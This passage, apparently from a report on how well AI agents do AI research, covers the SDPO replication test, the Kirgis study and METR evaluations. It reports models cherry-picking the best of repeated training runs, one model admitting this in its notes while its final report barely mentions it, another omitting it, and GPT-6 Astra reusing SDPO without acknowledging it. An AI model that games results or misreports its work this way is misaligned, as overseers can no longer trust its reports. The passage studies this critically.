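Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best ones. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above its true average. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned the practice only in passing, and Sol's report left it out.

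Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so they weren't taking the same test. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, even though both had probably seen the paper in training, so the models had trouble both coming up with ideas and implementing them.

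This test covers one technique and only a few attempts, and it is demanding because Epoch picked a paper whose idea had worked. Many capable researchers with the same computing time would also fail to match it, and without a group of people doing the same task, we can't say how far behind them the models are. But SDPO refines existing training methods, so matching it would be much easier than finding a successor to the transformer.

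In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished projects, so that the models could not have read the answers, and asked the projects' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, argues that most tests of AI research are too narrow because they use only tasks where success is easy to verify. Two projects are too few to establish a failure rate, and researchers may be stricter about questions they have worked on themselves. Still, the result agrees with METR's finding that models write code much better than they exercise judgement.

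More recent models have widened that difference, at least by improving on tasks that are easy to measure. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Much of the evidence came from a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which rewards the kind of refinement that efficiency figures record. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.
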